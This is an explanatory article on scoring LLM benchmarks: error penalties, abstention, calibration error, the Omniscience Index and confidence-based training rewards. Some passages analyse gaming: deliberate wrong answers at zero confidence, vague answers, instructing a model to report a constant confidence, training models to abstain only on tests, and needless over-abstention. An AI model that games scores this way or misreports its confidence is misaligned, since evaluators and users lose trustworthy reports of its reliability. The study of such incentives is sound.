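A real test has only a few thresholds. With the four used in the Nature experiment, a model with 55% confidence should make the same choices as one with 70%, because both numbers lie between the 50% and 75% thresholds. The average score over the four thresholds is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It rewards a model for placing its confidence in the right range, but not for greater precision within that range.

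The two scales are no longer equivalent when the organiser averages over thresholds. On the penalty scale, a right answer with confidence *q* earns an average of *q*, and a wrong one earns *q* + ln(1 − *q*). A wrong answer at 99% confidence therefore scores about −3.6, compared with 0.01 on the reward scale. Honesty is best on both scales, but the penalty scale gives high thresholds much more weight, and its loss for confident errors has no limit, like that of the log score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a developer can weight the thresholds in any way without rewarding a model for misreporting its confidence, and that honesty is strictly best if every threshold has some weight.

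### Deliberately wrong answers

Asking a model for an answer and its confidence, and using only the Brier score, works when the organiser fixes the claim, as Metaculus does, but not when the model writes its own answer. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a composer was born in 1685. If it reports this confidence, its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead answers "last Tuesday" with 0% confidence, its loss is 0 and it is perfectly calibrated. On ConfidenceBench's four-choice questions, a model can do this only if it knows that an option is wrong, but a model that can write anything can always find an answer that is certainly wrong.

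Adding a point for correctness removes the incentive. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

The model's expected reward is 0.36 for its honest answer about the composer and 0 for the deliberate error. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the expected reward is also highest for the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that this reward encourages both the best answer and an honest confidence.

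They also show that not every proper scoring rule will do. If a developer adds a point for correctness to the log score, an honest answer is expected to earn

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is negative when *p* is below about 65%. A model that is only 60% sure would then prefer a deliberate error with 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0. The averages over thresholds don't have this flaw, even the one with unlimited losses, because at every threshold a right answer earns more than a wrong one.

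Giving a point for a correct answer doesn't stop a model from being vague. If the grader accepts "the seventeenth century" and that answer is 95% likely to be right, its expected reward is 0.90, compared with 0.36 for "1685". Open rubrics and ordinary accuracy have the same weakness. The organiser has to say how specific an answer must be, and the grader has to enforce it.

### Training models with these rewards

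Developers can use the same formulas to train a model. In ordinary reasoning training, the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it learns to guess. Damani and colleagues instead subtracted the Brier loss from this reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

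The table compares the results. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
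| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On the kind of question it had trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. On other benchmarks, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while the new reward roughly halved the original error to 21 points, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. This worked almost as well, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 elsewhere, but it required running two models.

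Wu and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics. On 100 very hard math problems, its calibration error was 18 points, compared with 56 for a model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA, without further training, its calibration error was 46 points, down from 82 before the math training and about the same as that of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

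Wu and colleagues take this as proof that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The model improved a great deal, but it got only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions right and still had a Brier score of 0.341. If it had stated 6% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.055. The training made it less overconfident, but its confidence was still too high on questions outside mathematics.

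#### Why training on stated penalties first failed

Wu and colleagues found it harder to train a model to obey a stated penalty than to state its confidence. For the penalty, they put a random threshold in each question, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues had suggested, and set the penalty for errors to match it. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. They blamed the noise from mixing so many thresholds.

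*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The size of the penalty cancels out unless the group also includes an abstention, and groups with all three results were rare.

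He and colleagues removed the division, but then the largest penalties dominated the training. The penalty for an error is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. So they gradually rescaled the rewards during training until no penalty exceeded one point, which doesn't change when a model should answer.

With these changes, a small model learned to respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the older methods hardly changed as the threshold rose. At the 90% threshold, the small model was still overconfident on average, as the four larger models had been. The earlier failure came from the training method and does not mean that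 one model can't follow many penalties.

### When the user states no penalty

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. They got three different answers, all wrong, and no model abstained. A question with an open rubric would not have tested how the models respond when no penalty is stated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a rubric are closer to real use.

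A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still present guesses as facts in conversation. It might learn to be careful only when a question states a penalty, and to guess otherwise. None of the experiments above tests whether training a model to obey stated penalties also makes it more honest when none are stated. Damani and colleagues showed that calibration can partly carry over to new subjects, but they still asked the model for its confidence each time.

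Open rubrics at least remove a reason to train models to bluff. The newer OpenAI model abstained on 63.2% of questions by default and guessed when told to, so it could get a high accuracy score without guessing recklessly in ordinary use. An organiser could also ask each question once without a rubric and publish the error rate next to the open-rubric scores. This would show how a model behaves by default, though the organiser would again have to decide how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

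Ravikumar notes that a benchmark can influence which model a company selects for its chatbot, but the company still decides how to set the chatbot up. In medicine or law, where errors can do serious harm, the company can state a strict threshold in the instructions it gives the model before each conversation. A model that has learned to follow stated penalties would be useful there even if ordinary users never mention one.

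### Hedged answers and Burns's alternative

Sorting every response into right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out much of what people say when they are unsure. "I would guess 1685, but check it" counts as a full error if the year is wrong, although it misleads the reader less than a flat statement. A date that is off by a day gets the same penalty as one that is off by a century. One mistake in a biography with fifty claims could make the whole answer count as wrong. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories a "false trichotomy", but think them better than the two categories most benchmarks use. Exact probabilities would not always help, since few people want a chatbot to say that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

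In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) objects that a penalty depends only on the model's final choice. Suppose two models each assign 40% probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The first spreads 59% over the wrong options and puts 1% on "I don't know", while the second spreads 21% over the wrong options and puts 39% on "I don't know". Both would choose the correct option and receive the same score, although the second model's probabilities better reflect its lack of knowledge.

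Burns's Distributional Correctness Score measures this difference. It is

(probability of the correct option − total probability of wrong options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

The first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. A completely certain answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and complete abstention scores 0. Burns applied versions of the score to six models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, from a model that was 67.8% accurate on that benchmark.

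The score describes a model's uncertainty in more detail, but it is not proper. A model that believes one option has a 70% chance of being right and another 30% expects to score 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it reports those probabilities, but 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 if it claims certainty in the first option. A model maximises its expected score by putting 100% on the most likely option if that option's chance is above one half, and 100% on "I don't know" if it is below. Burns says that the score is meant to encourage trustworthy behavior, not calibrated probabilities, and lets an organiser change the threshold by weighting errors more heavily.

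A developer competing for first place could exploit this by making the model's probabilities more extreme. Once every model did so, the score would work like an ordinary penalty of 1 for errors and lose its extra detail. Burns's score also requires a fixed list of options and the model's probability for each. An organiser who has both can use Brier's original score, which is strictly proper.

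## Humanity's Last Exam and the Omniscience Index

Two prominent benchmarks already account for overconfidence, though neither states an error penalty in its questions. Humanity's Last Exam has each model state its confidence and reports the model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. The Omniscience Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

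### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the exam's 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. As they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they considered a question only if several leading models of the time had answered it incorrectly.

For each question on the test, a model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another language model checks the answer against the recorded answer. To calculate the calibration error, the organisers group answers with similar confidences and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They square the gaps, average them with each group weighted by its number of answers, and take the square root. A model that always gives 90% confidence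 and is right 30% of the time has a calibration error of 60 points.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

An error of 89 points implies that GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged roughly 80% to 90%, while fewer than 3% of its answers were right.

The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates this overconfidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 300 of them wrong. On a test built from those 300, its confidence will still be 70%, but it will get almost none right. The effect should be strongest for the models that the organisers used to filter the questions, and weaker for later ones.

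Calibration errors have since fallen. On 24 November 2026, the leading model in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second had an accuracy of 46.5% and the lowest calibration error in the list, 20. The third was almost as accurate as the second, at 46.4%, but its calibration error was 51.

Some of the improvement may come from greater knowledge rather than greater caution. A model that always gives 94% confidence has an error of 91 points if it gets 2.7% of answers right, but only 39 points if it gets 54.8% right. The leading model could therefore be as confident as GPT-4o was. The second model must be less confident, because an error of 20 points means its average confidence was at most about 67%.

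Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models only by accuracy, and it lists Sonnet 5.5 in fourth place without a calibration figure. Its overview page, *Leaderboards*, shows only the scores for HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis also asks models for their confidence on HLE-Diamond but counts only their accuracy. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it reported the model's accuracy on the exam, 37.5%, but no calibration error.

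### Why calibration error can't rank models

Ranking models by calibration error instead would reward the equivalent of forecasting the long-run average every day. A model that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

A second model might also be right 40% of the time but vary its confidence. It assigns 90% confidence to its answers on four questions in ten, and 85% of those are right. It assigns 10% to the rest, and 10% of those are right. Its calibration error is 3 points, so it would rank below the first model on that measure, but its Brier score is better, at 0.106 against 0.24.

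A developer could also reach the top of a ranking by calibration error with one line of instructions. Scale Labs publishes each model's accuracy, so the developer of a model that scores 46.5% could tell it to report 46.5% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error would fall from 20 to about zero, but its confidence would no longer indicate which answers are more likely to be correct.

Publishing accuracy beside calibration error doesn't solve this, because the two models in the example have the same accuracy and nearly the same calibration error. Damani and colleagues trained models with a better measure, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. Scale Labs doesn't publish this measure, but the accuracy and calibration error it does publish limit the range of each model's possible score. The square of the calibration error is the part of the Brier score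 that comes from miscalibration. The rest depends on how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and lies between 0 and *A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy. The table ignores small differences in confidence within each group.

| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Possible score for correctness minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
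| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | −0.04 to 0.20 |

Either of the top two models could come first, while the third would almost certainly rank below the second. Scale Labs could determine the order from the confidences it already collects.

### How the Omniscience Index works

Artificial Analysis introduced its index in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. They may give the right answer, a wrong answer, a partially correct one that isn't precise enough, or none. The formula is

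index = 100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gets as many answers wrong as right, or if it never answers.

Partially correct answers score zero, so a model can't gain points by being vague. If the recorded answer is 24.8, for example, "25" counts as partially correct. The grader also treats some hedged guesses as abstentions. A model that says it doesn't know who invented a thought experiment, but names two philosophers who might have, scores zero even if one of the names is right.

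Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, but

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not answered).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong answers and 1 abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, even though only 9 of its 99 answers were wrong.

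The table gives some results from the launch. Where Jackson and colleagues don't state a figure, it follows from the others and is approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

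Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the Omniscience Index. Claude 4.5 Haiku also scored higher on the index than GPT-5, with less than half as many correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to their accuracy.

The hallucination rate can't serve as a ranking by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In one Artificial Analysis ranking from before the questions changed in October 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

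### The ranking in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions and began to call the index a "net score". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that at the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but came third by net score, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not in the top three by either accuracy or net score.

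The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the first and third models by net score differed.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partially correct or not answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions right per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong. It would therefore score higher if the deduction for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 points. Jackson and colleagues had suggested that a future version might deduct only half a point. Claude Fable 5.1 would then score about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56.

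### The weight in the overall index

Many readers will see only the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis added the Omniscience questions to it in January 2026. From June, accuracy on them counted for 8% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate" (one minus the hallucination rate) for 4%. In September these weights rose to 10% and 5%, and stayed there when the new questions arrived in October.

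The Intelligence Index thus uses two separate components instead of the net score. Together they still favor the more cautious model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which earns about 10.3 of the 15 points, while Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. If all 15 points had been for accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 would have led by 10.2 to 8.8.

But this combination can penalize a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 68 questions out of 100 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and abstains on 10, much like Claude Fable 5.1. It earns

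10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 8.36 points.

If it then answers one of the 10 remaining questions correctly, it earns

10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 8.35 points.

The score falls because the correct answer takes an abstention out of the hallucination rate's denominator, so the 22 errors make up a larger share of what is left. More generally, if a model has accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, an additional answer improves its expected score only if the chance of being right is above

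1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*).

This threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 63% for Grok 4's launch results. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is above 100%, so no additional answer would help. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds a point.

### Do newer models abstain more?

Some companies' newer models guess much less often, but Anthropic's most accurate model does not. The table compares hallucination rates. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 follow from their accuracy and index scores.

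| Company | Earlier model | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 64% | Grok 4.20 | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 49% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 answered the new questions, so their hallucination rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 also did better than its rate suggests, giving wrong answers to 22% of all questions, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its hallucination rate was higher because it answered many more questions correctly and seldom abstained on the rest.

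Google's change is clearest in a comparison of two models that took the original test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index in November 2025, with an accuracy of about 53%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33, with an accuracy of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. Accuracy hardly changed, but wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%.

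### Did the index cause the change?

The index may have encouraged Google to train its models to abstain, and the timing fits, but companies may have been responding to earlier research that also shaped the index, or to complaints from customers. The index appeared two months after Kalai and colleagues had called for error penalties, and OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was already abstaining on half of the SimpleQA questions by then. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a penalty from the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA.

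The best evidence would be a company's records, which could show that it rejected one version of a model because of its Omniscience score or changed its training to improve that score. Without such records, researchers could test whether the improvement extends beyond the index. Artificial Analysis tells models that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. If a model abstains much more than its predecessor when given this instruction, but guesses just as often without it, its developer may have trained it for this kind of test. If it also abstains more in ordinary conversation and on unfamiliar benchmarks, a general change in training is more likely, though the index could still have been the reason for that change.

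Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September that private material, including the Omniscience questions, would make up 40% of the Intelligence Index, to make the index harder for AI companies to game. When the new questions came out in October, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that memorised answers didn't distort the scores. But a developer can make a model more willing to abstain without seeing any of the questions, so keeping them private doesn't prevent this.

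Anthropic also reports a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that tracks this number has a reason to discourage guessing even if public leaderboards don't. The measure has spread beyond Artificial Analysis, but the system card doesn't show that the index caused the spread.

### The unstated 50% threshold

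The index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis doesn't tell models this threshold. It tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

A model can lose its place in the ranking by being too cautious. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to one question in five. Each of these answers is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so withholding them all loses the model about 8 points on the index, which is as large as the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. The index therefore measures knowledge, judgment about that knowledge, and luck in guessing the penalty. An open rubric would remove the need to guess.

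Jackson and colleagues worried about a different consequence of the equal weighting. A model that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. They note that no model came close to this, and that even the one that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. The ranking makes sense if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, because a model that is wrong more often than right is then worse than no model. By November 2026 the leading models were scoring around 50, so refusing everything would no longer bring a model near the top.

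Equal weights don't suit every user. Someone looking for ideas to check may not mind errors much, while a hospital may consider one error as bad as three right answers are good. Readers can apply their own penalty *L* to the published figures by calculating

accuracy − *L* × hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. Claude Fable 5.1 might have done much better if the instructions had stated that penalty, because it could have withheld its less certain answers.

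## Changing a benchmark's scoring while keeping results comparable

Readers of a benchmark want to compare a new model with last year's results, and to compare models that respond in different ways, such as one that always answers and one that often abstains. Most also want a single ranking. A new scoring rule can damage any of these comparisons, and protecting one may harm another.

Suppose three models take the same test of 100 questions.

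| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

A leads until the penalty reaches 0.2, when B overtakes it. C passes A at a penalty of about 0.43, then passes B at 1 and leads from then on.

Model A got 5 more answers right than model B but 25 more wrong, so A is the better choice only for someone who would accept more than five extra errors to get one more right answer. B got 10 more right than model C and 10 more wrong, so the choice between them depends on whether an error does more harm than a right answer does good. More testing can't settle that, and an organiser who chooses one penalty is deciding for every reader how harmful errors are.

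Some scores contain a penalty without naming it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and summarized its results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. On a 100-question test this equals

2 × right / (100 + attempted).

A and C both have an F-score of 60%, and B has one of 64.7%. Answering another question raises a model's expected F-score if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A and C therefore gain from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right, the same threshold that a penalty of about 0.43 per wrong answer would set. The threshold rises with the F-score but never exceeds 50%, so models with different F-scores in effect face different penalties. Wei and colleagues noted that the F-score can reward guessing,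 and wrote that a fixed penalty would prevent this but that its size would be "somewhat arbitrary".

### Why an organiser can't simply rescore old runs

An organiser who has kept the old replies could apply a new penalty to them in minutes, but this would penalize models for guesses that carried no penalty when they were made.

A, B and C could be the same model. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions, 50% sure of 20 and about 17% sure of the other 30. If it answers everything, it gets A's results. If it skips the 30 questions it is least sure of, it gets B's, and if it answers only the 50 it is most sure of, it gets C's. If it knew the penalty and chose which questions to answer accordingly, it would score 60, 40 and 30, the best result in each column. Rescoring A's old replies at a penalty of 3 would give −60 and make A look far less knowledgeable than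 C.

Kalai and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models. With a hidden penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above GPT-5, and GPT-5 above Grok 4. When the question included the penalty, the three finished in the opposite order.

To make old and new models comparable, the organiser has to rerun the old models under the new rule. The best time to do this is when the rule changes, because companies eventually withdraw old models.

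### What a leaderboard could publish

The simplest way to keep new results comparable with old ones is to include a column with no penalty for wrong answers, in which models are told to guess if unsure. This column does not exactly match the old accuracy figures. The instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 9 percentage points, which a reader comparing it with an old result could mistake for progress. An organiser can run several models with both the old and new instructions and publish the difference. Readers may also keep quoting accuracy and ignore the other columns.

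#### Several stated penalties

A leaderboard could also publish a column for each of several stated penalties, so readers can choose the one that suits them. The leaderboard would then have no single winner, and each penalty would need its own run. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their whole experiment with four models, but long software tasks would cost much more per question than short factual ones.

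The columns are informative only if models respond to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. A sentence permitting abstention without mentioning a threshold produced an abstention rate of 55%.

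The 91% alone could mislead readers into thinking that the models were responding to a strict penalty. Without the extra line, the models were also inconsistent. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often models abstain, whether their decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions they answer.

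Larger models have given mixed results. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten others, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks. These models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose to 100. The two experiments used different models, questions and wording, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Until it is, scores from two leaderboards that word the same penalty differently may not be comparable.

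#### One average over several penalties

An organiser who wants a single ranking can average the scores over several penalties, with weights announced in advance. The ranking can depend on both the weights and the scale. With penalties of 0, 1 and 3, A, B and C average 6.7, 35 and 38.3, so C wins. The same three thresholds can instead be expressed as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 for abstaining, with no deduction for errors. A, B and C then average 60, 67.5 and 65.8, so B wins with the same replies.

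The order changes because the penalty scale gives high thresholds more weight than the reward scale, which is tied to the Brier score. On either scale, the average depends on a judgment about how to weigh errors. Separate columns would make that judgment visible, so the organiser should publish them alongside the average.

#### A numerical confidence

The organiser could instead ask every model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. One run is then enough to calculate accuracy and a proper score. The organiser can also estimate the model's score under any penalty for wrong answers by discarding answers whose confidence falls below the threshold chosen for that penalty.

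Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 and above for wrong answers. Discarding low-confidence answers gave all ten higher scores than letting them decide when to abstain. GPT-5-nano improved most, from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for penalty size. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. The models' stated confidence was useful for choosing which answers to discard, but it was too high.

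Correcting the confidence is difficult because a correction based on one set of questions may not work on another. Moon asked the small models whether their own answers were right, and used questions with known answers to turn their responses into better-calibrated probabilities. With a correction based on the test questions themselves, a 50% threshold gave clearly better scores than the "I abstain" instruction. With a 75% threshold and a correction based on one set of trivia questions, the method scored worse on another set than always abstaining.

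Scores based on confidence measure how well a program could use the model's confidence, whereas a stated penalty tests whether the model itself declines to answer when it should. A leaderboard shouldn't mix the two in one column.

### Why equally ignorant models can get different scores

Many benchmarks correct for chance, so that a model that knows nothing scores zero. On a four-choice test, deducting one third of a point for each wrong answer does this, because a random guess then earns 0.25 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. An organiser who collects probabilities might want a proper score that also gives zero to a model that knows nothing.

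Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score *equitable* if all unskilled forecasts of a certain type, such as always giving the same probability, have the same expected score. They proved in 2008 that no proper score is equitable, at least among scores that rate each forecast separately and then take the average.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and one forecaster says 30% every day while another says 50%. An equitable score would rate them the same, because neither can tell wet days from dry ones. But a strictly proper score has to rate the first one better, or a forecaster who believed 30% would have no reason to say it. Under the Brier score, always saying 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.30 for always saying 0%.

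The proof compares slopes. Let *S*₁(*p*) be the loss from a forecast *p* if the event happens and *S*₀(*p*) the loss if it does not. For honesty to give the lowest expected loss, the ratio of their slopes must be

*S*₀′ / *S*₁′ = −*p* / (1 − *p*),

which changes with the forecast. For all constant forecasts to have the same expected loss, the ratio must be −*π* / (1 − *π*), where *π* is the event's long-run frequency. That number is the same for every forecast, so no score can meet both conditions. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict also affects skill scores whose divisor depends on the outcomes, but they did not prove it.

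This changes how readers should interpret zero on a chance-corrected benchmark. On a four-choice test with Brier's original score, a model that gives each option 25% has a loss of 0.75. One that picks an option at random and gives it 100% has an expected loss of 1.5. If the organiser rescales the results so that the first model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the second scores −1 on average. A model that is right 40% of the time, well above chance, but always gives its answer 100% would score −0.6. A negative score can therefore come from overconfidence as well as ignorance.

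Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability for probability forecasts. They suggest comparing a forecaster with the best possible unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing forecasters' scores directly.

The theorem does not rule out chance correction when models only answer or abstain. But on a four-choice test, chance correction requires a penalty of exactly one third for a wrong answer, which encourages answering at any confidence above 25%. A leaderboard that rewards admitting ignorance has to score a model that guesses at random differently from an equally ignorant one that abstains. If the organiser raises the penalty to 1, the guessing model will score −0.5 on average and the abstaining model will score 0.

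### Larger penalties and lucky winners

A penalty also makes scores noisier. Suppose A takes a test of 1,000 questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each, independently. Each answer earns 1 or loses *L*, so the standard error of its average score, a measure of how much luck typically moves it, is

(1 + *L*) × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000).

In points per 100 questions, this is 1.5 with no penalty and 6.2 with a penalty of 3.

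For models that answer everything, a penalty of 3 multiplies both the gaps between scores and their standard errors by four. If another such model is right 62% of the time, its lead over A grows from 2 points to 8, but the two are as hard to tell apart as before. A reader used to accuracy scores may think a 6-point lead is large, when at this penalty it is equivalent to a lead of 1.5 points in accuracy. Models that abstain have less noisy scores. C's standard error at a penalty of 3 is only 2.8 points, so each column needs its own margins of error.

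Luck also affects which model comes first. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy on 1,000 questions would average about 62.4%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. With a penalty of 3, the winner's score would be about 9.5 points too high. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which reduces the effect.

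Xu and colleagues estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the published top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest estimate came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested the winner on the other half. The winner's uncorrected score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

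Luck inflates the leading score on SWE-bench Verified by an estimated 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Halving this inflation would take about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier because the data could not clearly separate them.

If all the models answer every question, a penalty of *L* multiplies the inflation by 1 + *L*, so a penalty of 3 would turn 0.9 points into 3.6. Reporting several columns of scores also gives each developer several chances at a lucky first place, which it can then advertise. The organiser can limit this by naming the main column before testing begins and listing models in tiers.

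### Deciding what counts as an abstention

If a grader confuses an error with an abstention, accuracy stays the same, but with a penalty of 3 per error, the score changes by three points. Suppose the grader mistakes five of C's abstentions for errors and five of B's errors for abstentions. C falls from 30 to 15 and B rises from 10 to 25, which puts B ahead.

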